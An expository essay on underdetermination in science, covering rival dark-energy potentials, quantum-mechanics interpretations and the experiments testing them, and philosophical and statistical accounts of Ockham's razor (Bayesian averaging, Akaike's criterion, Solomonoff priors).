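Wolf and Read think dark energy is a case of permanent underdetermination, like the mass of the photon. The simplest explanation of dark energy is that empty space has a constant energy density. Recent results from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies, favour dark energy that changes over time, at a significance of about four standard deviations. If that is right, the next simplest idea is a field, φ, that fills space and whose energy depends on its value. The field behaves like a ball rolling down a hill whose shape is given by a function V(φ), called the potential.

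Cosmologists can learn about the potential only through its effect on the expansion of the universe. They usually describe this effect using *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and approximate it as

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here *a* is the scale of the universe compared with today, *w*₀ is the value of *w* today, and *w*ₐ measures how *w* changes. For constant dark energy, *w*₀ is −1 and *w*ₐ is 0. Many different potentials can give almost the same values of *w*₀ and *w*ₐ.

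Consider two potentials, where V₀ and *f* are constants:

V₁ = V₀(1 − φ²/4f²)

V₂ = ½V₀(1 + cos(φ/f))

V₁ is a simple example of a hilltop model, and V₂ has the cosine shape of a model based on a hypothetical particle called a pseudo-Nambu–Goldstone boson. Near the top of the hill, where φ is small, cos(φ/f) is very close to 1 − φ²/2f², so the two potentials almost coincide. When φ is 0.2*f*, they differ by only about one part in 30,000 of V₀. Dark energy has dominated the universe only recently and has stayed close to constant, so the field can't have rolled far, and astronomers can measure only this first short stretch of the potential.

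Further down, the hills differ. At φ = π*f*, V₂ reaches its minimum of zero, and the field rocks back and forth around it. The expansion stops accelerating but continues. At the same φ, V₁ has fallen to about −1.5V₀ and keeps falling. This negative energy makes the universe stop expanding and collapse. Two models can therefore match all the measurements cosmologists have, or are likely to get, and still predict different ends for the universe.

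People alive during the collapse would know which model was right, so the models are not equivalent for every possible observer. Wolf and Read's claim is about what cosmologists can learn from where we are. They compare the problem to working out a liquid's molecular structure from its viscosity alone. They doubt that other kinds of measurement would help. If astronomers discovered a new force between bodies, for example, the simple models would fail, but the more complicated ones needed to replace them would leave even more room for rivals.

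### Three ways to respond

Wolf and Read consider three responses, and also apply them to inflation, where many different fields could have driven the early expansion.

Physicists can discriminate between rivals, preferring one for reasons other than its fit with the data. For inflation, the best candidate is the Higgs field, because it is the only fundamental field of the right type that experimenters have detected. The simplest version of Higgs inflation would have made the early universe far too uneven. The model works if the field also interacts directly with the curvature of spacetime, which physicists have independent reasons to expect. This version predicts a certain strength for the gravitational waves from inflation. Wolf and Read think it would be hard to take the other models as seriously if astronomers measured that strength. The case for the Higgs field would be much weaker if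 they didn't.

Physicists can also look for a wider theory that includes all the rivals, as modern quantum mechanics includes two earlier versions, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics. They have such a framework for inflation, but it is little more than a list of everything a field could do, with many quantities left open. It also covers only inflation itself, so physicists still need the individual models to explain how inflation ended and filled the universe with matter.

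Or they can keep only the common core, meaning whatever the rivals agree on. For the simplest dark-energy models, this is

V(φ) ≈ V₀ ± ½m²φ²

where *m* is the field's mass. Wolf and Read like this option. The formula survives even if some of the models behind it turn out to be faulty, its equations are much easier to solve, and cosmologists can test a whole family of models at once. They compare it to describing water as a fluid without mentioning molecules. The same approach doesn't work for inflation, which is over, so a description of its first stretch leaves out too much.

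Dropping absolute velocity from Newton's theory also keeps only the common core, but it discards nothing we wanted to know. With dark energy, we lose the answer to whether the universe will collapse, because the formula describes only the part of the hill near the top. Wolf and Read accept that their solution doesn't tell us which of the original models is true. They also point out that a common core is just one more competing theory until someone gives a reason to prefer it, such as its simplicity.

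### When the rivals are equally good

Many realists expect simplicity, explanatory power and other theoretical virtues to break such ties. Tulodziecki argues that the virtues can also fail to favor either theory. Two theories might have the same virtues to the same degree. More often, one explains more and the other makes bolder predictions, or one is strong on a few important virtues and the other has many minor ones. So even if we could prove that virtuous theories are more likely to be true, we might still not know which of the two to believe.

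She thinks we should expect ties in a real scientific controversy, because scientists take a rival seriously only if it has virtues of its own. The dark-energy models, for example, each use a single field and a short formula, and Wolf and Read consider them roughly equal in simplicity.

This does not help the theory that fossils were planted, or the theory that the trails behind aircraft contain secret chemicals. People who believe the second theory can fit it to the evidence only by supposing that meteorologists, airlines and regulators are all lying. Tulodziecki thinks the virtues help scientists tell serious rivals from theories like these, but she denies that any general argument shows that the virtues can settle disputes between serious rivals. Whether they can depends on what scientists are trying to find out and whether a virtue helps them do it, so we have to look at each case. Some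 disputes will stay unsettled, and she thinks they should.

### Acting without choosing a theory

People sometimes have to act before anyone has settled which theory is true. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) argues that they don't need to pick one. He criticizes Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory. He finds "simplicity" vague, knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and says nobody has shown that choosing them leads to better decisions.

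Manski thinks researchers should report every possibility that the evidence leaves open. Suppose a hospital loses touch with 20% of its patients, and 75% of the others survive. The overall survival rate is then between 60% and 80%. Treating more patients won't narrow this range if the hospital keeps losing touch with the same share of them. To give a single figure, the researchers would have to assume something about the missing patients, such as that they survived at the same rate as the rest.

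He then recommends choosing by minimax regret. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have been. For each action, you work out the greatest regret you could have under any of the remaining theories, and you choose the action for which this is smallest.

Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B cures between 30% and 90%. A doctor who looks only at the worst case would choose A, which cures at least 40% rather than 30%. But the greatest regret from choosing A is 50 points, when A cures 40% and B would have cured 90%. The greatest regret from choosing B is 30 points, when B cures 30% and A would have cured 60%. B is therefore the minimax-regret choice. If the doctor can give different treatments to different patients, the minimax-regret choice is to give B to 62.5% of them and A to the rest, which reduces the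 greatest regret to just under 19 points.

Manski and his colleagues have applied the same method to climate policy. They recommend taking several credible climate models into account when choosing a policy, because several dozen groups run such models and nobody can say which is best.

The method needs a list of the theories that might be true. Manski acknowledges that it can't deal with theories nobody has thought of, which are the ones that worry Stanford. It also has trouble with untestable theories that anyone can invent. Suppose someone adds the theory that treatment B causes terrible suffering to a person nobody can ever observe. No evidence counts against this theory, and if the suffering is bad enough, the greatest regret from choosing B will always be larger than that from choosing A. Someone else can invent the same kind of theory about A.

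Manski would leave both theories out, because he wants the list to contain only credible ones. But we can't show from the evidence that they aren't credible, so we need some other reason to exclude them. The obvious reason is that they add an unobservable victim unnecessarily, which is very close to the kind of appeal to simplicity that he distrusts.

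## Quantum mechanics as a test case

Boge suggested that the competing accounts of quantum mechanics may be the only interesting real example of rival theories with identical predictions. Physicists have used quantum mechanics for a century, including to design computer chips and medical scanners. They agree on how to calculate with it but disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement.

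### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its wave function, and an equation that Erwin Schrödinger devised in 1926 determines how the wave function changes over time. Take an electron, which has a property called spin. A suitable device always finds the spin to be either up or down. But physicists can also prepare an electron in a combination of the two, called a superposition, such as

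0.8 |up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩

The numbers are called amplitudes. Their squares are the probabilities of the two results, here 0.64 for up and 0.36 for down. This is the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born.

Superpositions have effects that are hard to explain if the electron was already up or down and the amplitudes only describe our ignorance. Suppose physicists send electrons one at a time through a barrier with two slits. Some places that electrons reach when one slit is open receive almost none when both are open, as if something had gone through both slits and cancelled itself out.

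The trouble starts when we include the measuring device in the calculation. Schrödinger's equation turns a combination of starting states into the same combination of results. If the device shows "up" for an up electron and "down" for a down electron, then the superposition above becomes

0.8 |electron up, device shows "up"⟩ + 0.6 |electron down, device shows "down"⟩

Including the person who reads the device in the quantum description only extends the superposition to that person, yet anyone who looks sees a single result. In 1995 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described the problem as a conflict between three claims, at least one of which must be false: the wave function describes a system completely, it always obeys Schrödinger's equation, and each measurement has one outcome.

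### Ways to solve it

Most students learn a version of the Copenhagen interpretation, which comes from Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. In the usual textbook form, the wave function obeys Schrödinger's equation until someone makes a measurement. It then collapses at random to one of the possible results, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This works well in practice, but *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) points out that it doesn't explain exactly what a measurement is or how it causes the collapse. Measuring devices are made of atoms, so it is unclear why they should be exempt from the equation that atoms obey.

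In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that the wave function never collapses and that both results happen. After the measurement, one version of the observer sees "up" and another sees "down". The device and its surroundings contain so many particles that the two parts of the wave function practically stop affecting each other, a process called decoherence. Each version of the observer therefore seems to live in a world with a single result. Physicists call Everett's proposal the many-worlds interpretation. It is different from the multiverse of cosmology, whose universes are distant regions of space.

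David Bohm's theory of 1952, which revived an idea of Louis de Broglie's, keeps the single result but adds something to the wave function. Particles always have definite positions, and the wave function guides them. The velocity of a particle of mass *m* is

v = (ħ/m) ∇S

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and ∇S is the rate at which the phase of the wave changes from place to place. In the electron example, the wave still splits into two parts, but the particles that make up the device end up in only one of them. The result looks random because nobody can know exactly where the particles started.

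Physical collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation so that wave functions collapse without any measurement. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber suggested that each particle has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second of suddenly becoming localised. This would happen to a single particle about once every 300 million years on average. But a pointer on a dial has something like 10²³ particles, so about ten million collapses would occur in it every second. Because the particles' positions are linked, each collapse fixes the position of the whole pointer.

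On another view, called QBism, a quantum state expresses only what a particular person, or "agent", expects to experience. Collapse is just the agent changing her expectations when she sees a result, so there is no puzzle about what a measurement does to the wave function. But according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, QBists must accept that quantum theory can't describe a single reality for all observers.

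### What experiments could distinguish

Textbook quantum mechanics, many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and QBism give the same predictions for every currently feasible experiment. For Bohmian mechanics, this depends on the assumption that particles' initial positions follow the Born rule. The guiding equation then ensures that their later positions do too.

In principle, an experiment could distinguish some of these theories. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed one in which an observer makes a measurement and physicists outside then reverse every step of it. If the wave function never collapsed, they would recover the original superposition, and a test for it would succeed every time. If the wave function collapsed during the measurement, the test would succeed only about 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²) for the superposition above, with amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6. Nobody can reverse a measurement by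 a human observer in this way. Even if they could, a defender of the textbook account might say that the collapse happens only when the people outside look.

People sometimes claim evidence for one of these theories without noticing that the others predict the same thing. In 2024 Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google Quantum AI, said that a very fast calculation by the company's Willow quantum chip "lends credence" to the idea that quantum computers work in many parallel universes. But Bohmian mechanics predicts the same output.

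### Searching for physical collapse

Physical collapse theories predict effects that ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't. Random collapses would constantly jostle particles, which would slightly heat matter and make charged particles give off radiation. Physicists have looked for these effects in cold atoms, tiny vibrating beams, gravitational-wave detectors and the heat of astronomical objects.

Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for the radiation with a detector built to find dark matter. The detector contains 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon and sits under a mountain at Gran Sasso in Italy. The team found no significant excess of X-rays in four months of data.

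Aprile and colleagues tested a continuous version of the 1986 theory, in which λ is the collapse rate and *r* is the distance beyond which superpositions break down. The amount of radiation the theory predicts depends on λ/*r*². Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber had suggested a λ of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second and an *r* of about 10⁻⁷ metres, which makes λ/*r*² about 0.01 per second per square metre. Aprile and colleagues found that it must be below 0.003, at 90% confidence, and their experiment was the first to exclude the values originally proposed.

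Collapse theorists can choose a smaller λ, but if collapse is too weak, it no longer explains why we see single results. One common requirement is that a superposition of a barely visible graphene disc, about 10 micrometres in radius, should collapse within a hundredth of a second, before anyone could see the superposition. Unlike the photon's mass, λ therefore has a lower limit, so experimenters might eventually rule out every useful value in this model.

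They would then have to deal with its variants. The XENONnT limit assumes that the noise behind the collapses is equally strong at all frequencies. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) gives a formula for noise that fades at high frequencies. If the noise fades above an energy E₀, the limit from X-rays of energy E becomes weaker by a factor of 1 + (E/E₀)², which is 101 when E is ten times E₀.

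Another collapse theory involves gravity. Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently argued that a massive object can't stay in a superposition of two places for long, because each place goes with a different gravitational field. They estimated that the superposition lasts for a time

τ = ħ/E

where E is a gravitational energy that depends on how different the two arrangements of mass are. If particles were points, E would be infinite and collapse would be instantaneous, so theorists have to treat each particle's mass as spread over some distance R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation.

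One natural choice for R₀ is the spread in an atomic nucleus's position in a crystal. For the germanium in a detector at Gran Sasso, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. In 2021 physicists inferred from the lack of radiation there that R₀ must be at least eleven times larger. The XENONnT data have since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

Some people concluded that the 2021 experiment had refuted the Diósi-Penrose theory, or even any role for gravity in collapse. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti et al., October 2026), written by a group that includes Diósi and others from the 2021 team, explains why this goes too far: "An experiment falsifies predictions, not motivations." The experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's equation for how collapse happens and Penrose's choice of R₀. Penrose himself gave only the lifetime of a superposition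 and no equation for its collapse, so his proposal doesn't predict any radiation.

This is Duhem's point about groups of hypotheses, and it could easily become an excuse. Curceanu and colleagues therefore add a condition much like Popper's rule about auxiliary assumptions. Anyone who changes the noise to avoid the limits must say exactly how it changes, and the modified model must then be tested by other experiments at lower frequencies.

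### The speed of photons inside a barrier

*Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics* (Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in July 2025, describes an experiment that seemed to count against Bohmian mechanics. The researchers trapped light between two mirrors about 15 micrometres apart. As the photons bounce between the mirrors, they also drift sideways, much as particles with a tiny mass would. The researchers shaped one mirror's surface so that the photons drifted along a channel towards a step in energy.

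A classical particle without enough energy to climb the step would turn back at the edge. But a quantum wave function extends a short way into the step and decays exponentially, so there is some chance of finding photons there. A little light leaks through the mirrors, so the team could photograph where the photons were.

To measure their speed, the team added a second channel beside the first, beginning at the step. Photons can cross between the channels at a known rate J. If they all start in the first channel, the fraction in the second after a short time *t* is about (J*t*)². A photon moving at speed *v* travels a distance *x* in a time *x*/*v*, so at that distance the fraction should be about

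(Jx/v)²

The team measured how this fraction grew with distance and used this to work out *v*. *Measuring Particle Motion Where It Shouldn't Exist* compares the method to finding the speed of a stone thrown horizontally from a cliff. If you know how fast gravity makes the stone fall, you can work out its horizontal speed from the shape of its path.

The method gave the expected speed for photons with enough energy to get over the step. Photons without enough energy seemed to travel at around 2,000 kilometres per second, and to go faster the less energy they had.

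The Bohmian guiding equation instead implies that the particles should be at rest in an idealised wave that only dies away, because the phase of such a wave is the same everywhere. The team measured the phase separately by making the light interfere with its own mirror image. They converted the result to a velocity of 59 ± 42 kilometres per second, which is consistent with zero. Bohmian mechanics therefore seemed to imply that the photons were at rest where the team had measured them moving.

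The full abstract of *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet, 2025) is "No, it does not." The experimenters had photographed how many photons were in each channel at each distance. Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics predict the same numbers, so the photographs couldn't refute one without refuting the other. Drezet and colleagues also calculated that light leaking through the mirrors would give the photons a small Bohmian velocity, about 30 kilometres per second, which fits the interference measurement.

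They still had to explain why the method gave 2,000. Inside the step, the wave function is a sum of two patterns, each spread over both channels. At the edge, the patterns reinforce each other in the first channel and cancel in the second. One pattern decays faster than the other, so further in they cancel less completely and the second channel's share grows. On this account, *v* reflects the difference between the two decay rates, not how long any photon has been travelling.

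Beck, Goldstein and colleagues developed this reply in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* in June 2026. They say the method assumes that the time a photon takes to change channels depends only on the coupling between the channels. This is a good approximation for photons travelling over the step. Inside the step, the approximation fails in both standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory, because motion between the channels is no longer independent of motion along them.

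The experimenters had also supported their speeds with an estimate of how long photons stay in the step. Beck and colleagues object that the formula behind this estimate averages over all the incoming photons, including those that turn back without entering. If we count only the photons that enter, the time is much longer and agrees with the Bohmian prediction. Beck and colleagues call this a confirmation of Bohmian mechanics, but they also say that the formula holds for any trajectories that match the standard probabilities, so the agreement is no reason to prefer Bohm's.

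Physicists outside this exchange have also criticised the method. In *Instantaneous velocity during quantum tunnelling*, Shang, Dou and colleagues (2025) say that calculating speed from where particles are likely to be, rather than from how probability flows, can give a nonzero speed when nothing is moving.

The experimenters, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), stand by their challenge in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, a reply they revised in 2026. They accept that Bohmian mechanics predicts the right number of photons everywhere, but say they were testing whether its guiding equation describes how the photons move. Over short distances, the second channel's share of the photons grows in the same way whether or not they have enough energy for the step. The experimenters ask why a method that measures speed correctly in one case should stop doing so in the other,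 and they won't accept an answer that assumes the guiding equation.

They also point out that equations other than the guiding equation give the right probabilities, and they construct one. In their model, photons enter the step at the measured speed, turn around at random depths and come back at the same speed. The flows in the two directions cancel, and the photons are distributed as in standard quantum mechanics.

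But this model makes it harder to see the experiment as a test. It predicts the same photographs as Bohm's theory, so the photographs aren't evidence for one over the other. To prefer the new model, we would have to accept that *v* is really the photons' speed, which Bohmians deny. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it gives the photons no definite paths and so no speeds of the Bohmian kind.

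When someone claims evidence that separates two theories with provably identical predictions, either the proof has a gap or the argument relies on an assumption that one side can reject. Here both sides accept the proof for the photographs, so they disagree about the assumption. The experimenters still have a point against the Bohmians. If many guiding equations fit every possible photograph, Bohmians face underdetermination within their own theory and need some other reason to prefer their own equation.

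### Whether many-worlds is simpler

Since experiments don't decide between many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and the textbook account, people often appeal to simplicity. Yudkowsky argues for many-worlds on these grounds in a 2008 series of essays on quantum physics. All three theories use Schrödinger's equation. Many-worlds adds nothing to it, while the textbook account adds a law of collapse. Yudkowsky argues that this law would be unlike anything else in fundamental physics, because it would be random and discontinuous and would act instantly across any distance.

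The obvious objection to many-worlds is its enormous number of worlds. Yudkowsky answers that we should judge a theory's simplicity by counting its laws, not the things it implies exist. On his view, Schrödinger's equation implies that the other worlds exist, just as the laws of physics imply that the spaceship still exists beyond the cosmic horizon.

Philosophers call a theory elegant if its principles are few and concise, and parsimonious if it posits few things or few kinds of thing. The many-worlds interpretation does well on elegance, but whether it does badly on parsimony depends on whether its worlds are counted individually or as one kind of thing.

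Schrödinger's equation may also not be enough by itself, because many-worlds still has to account for the Born rule. In the electron example, "up" should have a probability of 64%. But if both results certainly happen, it is hard to see what has a 64% chance. Treating the two resulting worlds as equally likely gives 50%, which is wrong. If physicists repeat the measurement on a hundred electrons, there will be a world for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results. In most of these worlds, about half the results are "up", so the observers there would conclude that quantum mechanics is false.

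Defenders therefore need a reason to give some worlds more weight than others. Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have argued that a rational person who knew she was about to split would bet according to the Born rule. Carroll and Charles Sebens consider someone who has already split but hasn't yet looked at the result, and argue that she should use the Born rule to estimate which world she is in. Critics say these arguments rely on assumptions about rationality that nobody would accept without already believing the rule. Yudkowsky considers the origin of the probabilities unsolved.

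If the arguments for deriving the Born rule fail, many-worlds needs the rule as an extra postulate. The textbook account needs it too, so many-worlds could still have the shorter list of laws. But in the textbook account, the rule gives the probability that one outcome will occur rather than another, and its meaning is less clear in many-worlds, where every possible outcome occurs.

Critics also ask when the branching happens. Schrödinger's equation has no term for worlds, and decoherence is gradual, so there is no exact moment when one world becomes two and no exact number of worlds. Defenders can use this to answer the argument about 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, since we can't give every world equal weight if we can't count them. But it also means the worlds are only approximate patterns in the wave function, and some critics doubt that such patterns can make up tables and people.

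In Bohmian mechanics there is one world, and probability is simply uncertainty about where the particles are. To get this, Bohmians add the particles, the guiding equation and an assumption about starting positions. Deutsch objects that they haven't removed the other worlds, because the wave function still contains all the branches. Bohmians answer that people consist of particles, so a branch without particles has nobody in it. Their theory also requires instantaneous influences at a distance, which are hard to reconcile with special relativity.

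So each side can name a sense in which its own theory is simpler. To settle the question, they would have to agree on what to count and on how many extra worlds are worth accepting to avoid one extra law.

### What physicists believe

In 2025 *Nature* emailed a survey on quantum mechanics to more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published papers involving the theory, and also invited people at a meeting for its centenary to take part. More than 1,100 replied, most of them physicists. Gibney calls the survey the largest on the subject, but fewer than one in ten invitees took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

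The most common choice was the Copenhagen interpretation, at 36%. Another 17% chose views on which quantum mechanics is about information or knowledge, 15% chose many-worlds, 7% chose Bohmian mechanics and 4% chose physical collapse. A few wrote in QBism. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that opinions varied among physicists at every career stage, so generational change doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

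Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the rest called it merely adequate or a useful tool in some circumstances. Van Fraassen would not object to this attitude. People who chose the same interpretation didn't always mean the same thing by it. Of those who chose Copenhagen, 29% said the wave function is real and 63% said it is only information about probabilities. Copenhagen was much less popular, at 20%, among people who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics.

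Even so, 58% of respondents expected experimental results to help decide between the viable approaches. Experiments could well show whether physical collapse occurs. To decide between the other approaches, physicists would probably need something like Deutsch's reversed measurement, or a new theory that fits one interpretation better than the rest. About three-quarters of respondents thought that a more complete theory would eventually replace quantum mechanics.

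## Whether simplicity is a guide to truth when predictions are identical

Supporters of many-worlds and of Bohmian mechanics can each correctly call their own theory simpler, because simplicity can mean either elegance or parsimony. Many-worlds is more elegant if it needs fewer laws, while Bohm's theory may be more parsimonious because it has only one world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, gaining elegance typically means losing parsimony, and vice versa. For example, Le Verrier avoided complicating Newton's laws by proposing an extra planet, Neptune.

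Parsimony can also mean positing few kinds of thing or few individual things. The philosopher David Lewis cared only about the number of kinds, but physicists seem to count individuals too. In the 1930s they were puzzled that half a unit of spin went missing when certain radioactive atoms emitted electrons. They proposed that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried it away. Ten neutrinos with a twentieth of a unit each would have accounted for the missing spin equally well, but that theory would have needed an extra law that the ten are always emitted together, to explain why no experiment had ever found just a twentieth of a unit missing. So physicists had a reason to prefer one neutrino apart from its being fewer particles.

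Simpler theories are easier to use, but it is much less clear why they should be more likely to be true, especially when no observation could favour them over their rivals.

### Silence and denial

Philosophers call the preference for simpler theories Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Elliott Sober (2026) separates two versions of it in *Ockham's Razor*. Suppose A is enough to explain something. Under the razor of silence, you assert A and say nothing about a further claim B, while under the razor of denial you also assert that B is false.

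Staying silent about B is easy to justify. As in the chemists' supernova example, A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, so people who stop asserting B never lower their chance of being right.

No such rule supports denying that an extra thing exists. "My neighbour has a cat" is at least as probable as "my neighbour has a cat with a tail". But "my neighbour has a cat with a tail" is far more probable than "my neighbour has a cat with no tail", although the claim with no tail posits fewer things. Sober's earlier article *Parsimony* makes the same point about causes. An event is at least as likely to have one or more causes as to have two or more, but it doesn't follow that exactly one is more likely than exactly two.

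Psychologists have used both razors. B. F. Skinner thought that claims about inner states could not alter the relationship between a stimulus and a response, so he left them out of his psychology without denying that inner states exist. C. Lloyd Morgan thought if a lower mental faculty is enough to explain an animal's behaviour, we should deny that the animal has a higher one. Such a denial needs support from facts about animals, which Morgan believed Darwin's theory provided.

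The razor of silence doesn't help us choose between paleontology and the story that Satan planted the fossils, because the story contradicts paleontology instead of adding to it. The rule about conjunctions implies only that neither account can be more probable than the claim that the bones are where they are. Someone who applied the razor strictly would have no opinion about whether dinosaurs left the bones or Satan planted them.

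### How data can favour a simpler theory

Popper identified simplicity with falsifiability, and he compared theories by how much data it takes to refute them. Suppose physicists heat a sealed pot to different temperatures and plot the pressure inside. A straight line can pass through any two of their points, so they need at least three to refute the hypothesis that the relationship is linear:

y = a + bx

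A parabola can pass through any three, so they need at least four to refute

y = a + bx + cx²

The linear hypothesis is therefore easier to refute, which for Popper makes it simpler.

Sober objects that this works only for families of curves. One point is enough to refute either a particular line, such as y = 2 + 3x, or a particular parabola, so Popper has to call them equally simple. Being easy to refute also isn't a reason to think a theory is true. Popper agreed, and held that simpler theories are less probable because they have more content.

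In Bayesian statistics, data can make a simpler theory more probable. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, in some particular order. One theory is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has some fixed chance *p* of landing heads, and that before the tosses every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The second theory is more complicated because it leaves the value of *p* open, which makes *p* an adjustable parameter.

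If the coin is fair, the probability of this exact sequence is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

For the second theory, we have to average over all the values of *p*:

∫₀¹ p⁵(1 − p)⁵ dp = (5! × 5!)/11! = 1/2772

The sequence is about 2.7 times as probable if the coin is fair. Someone who began with even odds should now put the odds that it is fair at about 2.7 to 1.

The second theory can match the first by setting *p* to 1/2. It scores lower because its average also includes values like 0.9, which gives this sequence a probability of only about 1 in 169,000. If the coin had landed heads nine times, this flexibility would have helped. The fair coin would still give 1/1024, but the average would be 1/110, so the data would favour the more complicated theory by about 9 to 1.

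The simpler theory's advantage grows with more data, as long as the results keep fitting it. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the fair coin is ahead by about 8 to 1. In 1978 the statistician Gideon Schwarz published an approximation for such averages. It takes the probability of the data at the best setting of the parameters and divides it by about √N for each parameter, where N is the number of observations. Here that means dividing by 10, which puts the fair coin ahead by 10 to 1, close to the exact figure.

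### Predicting new data

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike instead asked how well a model would predict new data. A scientist first sets the model's adjustable parameters to fit the old data, then uses the fitted model to make predictions. But the old data contain a pattern as well as chance variation, and a flexible model also fits the chance variation, which won't recur in the same way.

In 1973 Akaike proved that, under certain assumptions, we can estimate a model's predictive accuracy by

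log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. The estimate can be too high or too low in a particular case, but on average it is approximately right. Malcolm Forster and Sober brought the result to philosophers' attention in 1994.

The fair-coin theory has no adjustable parameters, and its rival has one, the probability of heads *p*. After five heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting value of *p* is 1/2, so both theories give the data a probability of 1/1024, whose natural logarithm is −6.9. The fair coin scores −6.9, and its rival scores −7.9 because it loses one point for its parameter. The fair coin still scores higher if seven of the ten tosses are heads, but not if eight are.

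Akaike's criterion gives a good reason to use simple models, but not to believe them. Sober points out that a model known to be false often scores higher than one known to be true. No real coin is perfectly fair, for example, but if a coin is nearly fair and you have seen only ten tosses, assuming it is fair will on average give better predictions than using the proportion of heads you saw.

Tom Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) reports a consensus that philosophers can learn only a limited amount from such methods. Akaike's criterion doesn't explain, for instance, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. Sterkenburg offers a different argument, using a program that learns to recognise sea bass in underwater photographs. The program's success on photographs it has already seen is a good guide to its success on new ones if it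 chooses from a limited set of rules, but a poor guide if the set is so flexible that some rule fits any labelling of the photographs. The argument justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, but it too is about predicting well.

### When the predictions are identical

Suppose someone claims that the coin is heavily weighted, but that an undetectable demon nudges every toss so that the coin behaves exactly like a fair one. This theory also gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024.

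Popper's measure can't separate the two theories, because any result that counts against one counts equally against the other. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the tosses don't change the odds between them. Akaike's criterion doesn't help either, since the theories will predict new tosses equally well.

Akaike's formula gives no sound reason to reject van Fraassen's drifting universe. The speed and direction of the drift take three numbers to specify, and counting them as adjustable parameters takes three points off the theory's score. But Newton's theory predicts equally well with or without the drift, so the deduction must be a mistake. Akaike's proof assumes that if scientists estimated each parameter many times from different data, the estimates would form a bell curve. The drift doesn't affect the data, so scientists can't estimate it and the proof doesn't apply to it. Bayesian averaging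 over velocities correctly gives no penalty, because every velocity makes the data equally probable.

The data can still seem to refute the hypothesis that Satan planted the fossils. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) discusses an argument that would support this. Satan could have followed any of, say, a thousand burial plans, only one of which puts the bones where paleontologists expect. To treat the two hypotheses fairly, we give each a probability of 1/2, and splitting Satan's half equally among his plans gives each plan 1/2000. The bones then rule out 999 of the plans, which leaves odds of 1,000 to 1 for paleontology.

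Kelly objects that the surviving version of the complicated theory fitted the data as well as the simple theory did, and ended up less probable only because we gave it a lower prior. Someone who thinks a deceiver would obviously choose the most convincing plan would give that plan the complicated theory's whole prior of 1/2, and end up with even odds. Giving the two theories equal priors means giving their versions unequal priors, and vice versa, so Kelly thinks no choice of priors is neutral.

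### Putting simplicity into the prior

Some Bayesians have therefore built a preference for simplicity into the prior. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. In a later version, Jeffreys added up numbers such as an equation's degree and the sizes of its coefficients, and halved the prior each time the total rose by one.

Popper pointed out that this contradicts the rules of probability when applied to families of curves. Every straight line also belongs to the parabola family, with *c* equal to 0, so "the truth is some line" can't be more probable than "the truth is in the parabola family". Colin Howson's solution was to compare lines with parabolas whose *c* is not 0. But then we need a reason to think that *c* is more likely to be exactly 0 than nonzero. Sober compares this to dropping a sharp pin on a line a mile long and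 betting that it will land exactly at the beginning.

If there are infinitely many theories and their prior probabilities add up to 1, at most a thousand can have a prior of 1/1000 or more. The priors must therefore eventually become tiny as we go down a list of the theories. But this is true however we order the list, so it doesn't show that simpler theories should get higher priors.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way of ordering hypotheses by simplicity, using computer programs. If each binary digit, or bit, of a program is chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. An output that a short program can produce is therefore much more likely to appear than one that needs a long program. An output's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

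To apply this to the planted fossils, suppose that the computer must print a complete history of the world, including the animals, the bones and anyone who buried them. Say the shortest program for paleontology's history has 1,000 bits. The program for Satan's history still has to work out where the bones would lie if dinosaurs had lived, and it also has to remove the dinosaurs and put in Satan. If this makes it 20 bits longer, the prior odds in favour of paleontology are

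2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

or about a million to one. (The real programs would be far longer, but only the difference between them matters.)

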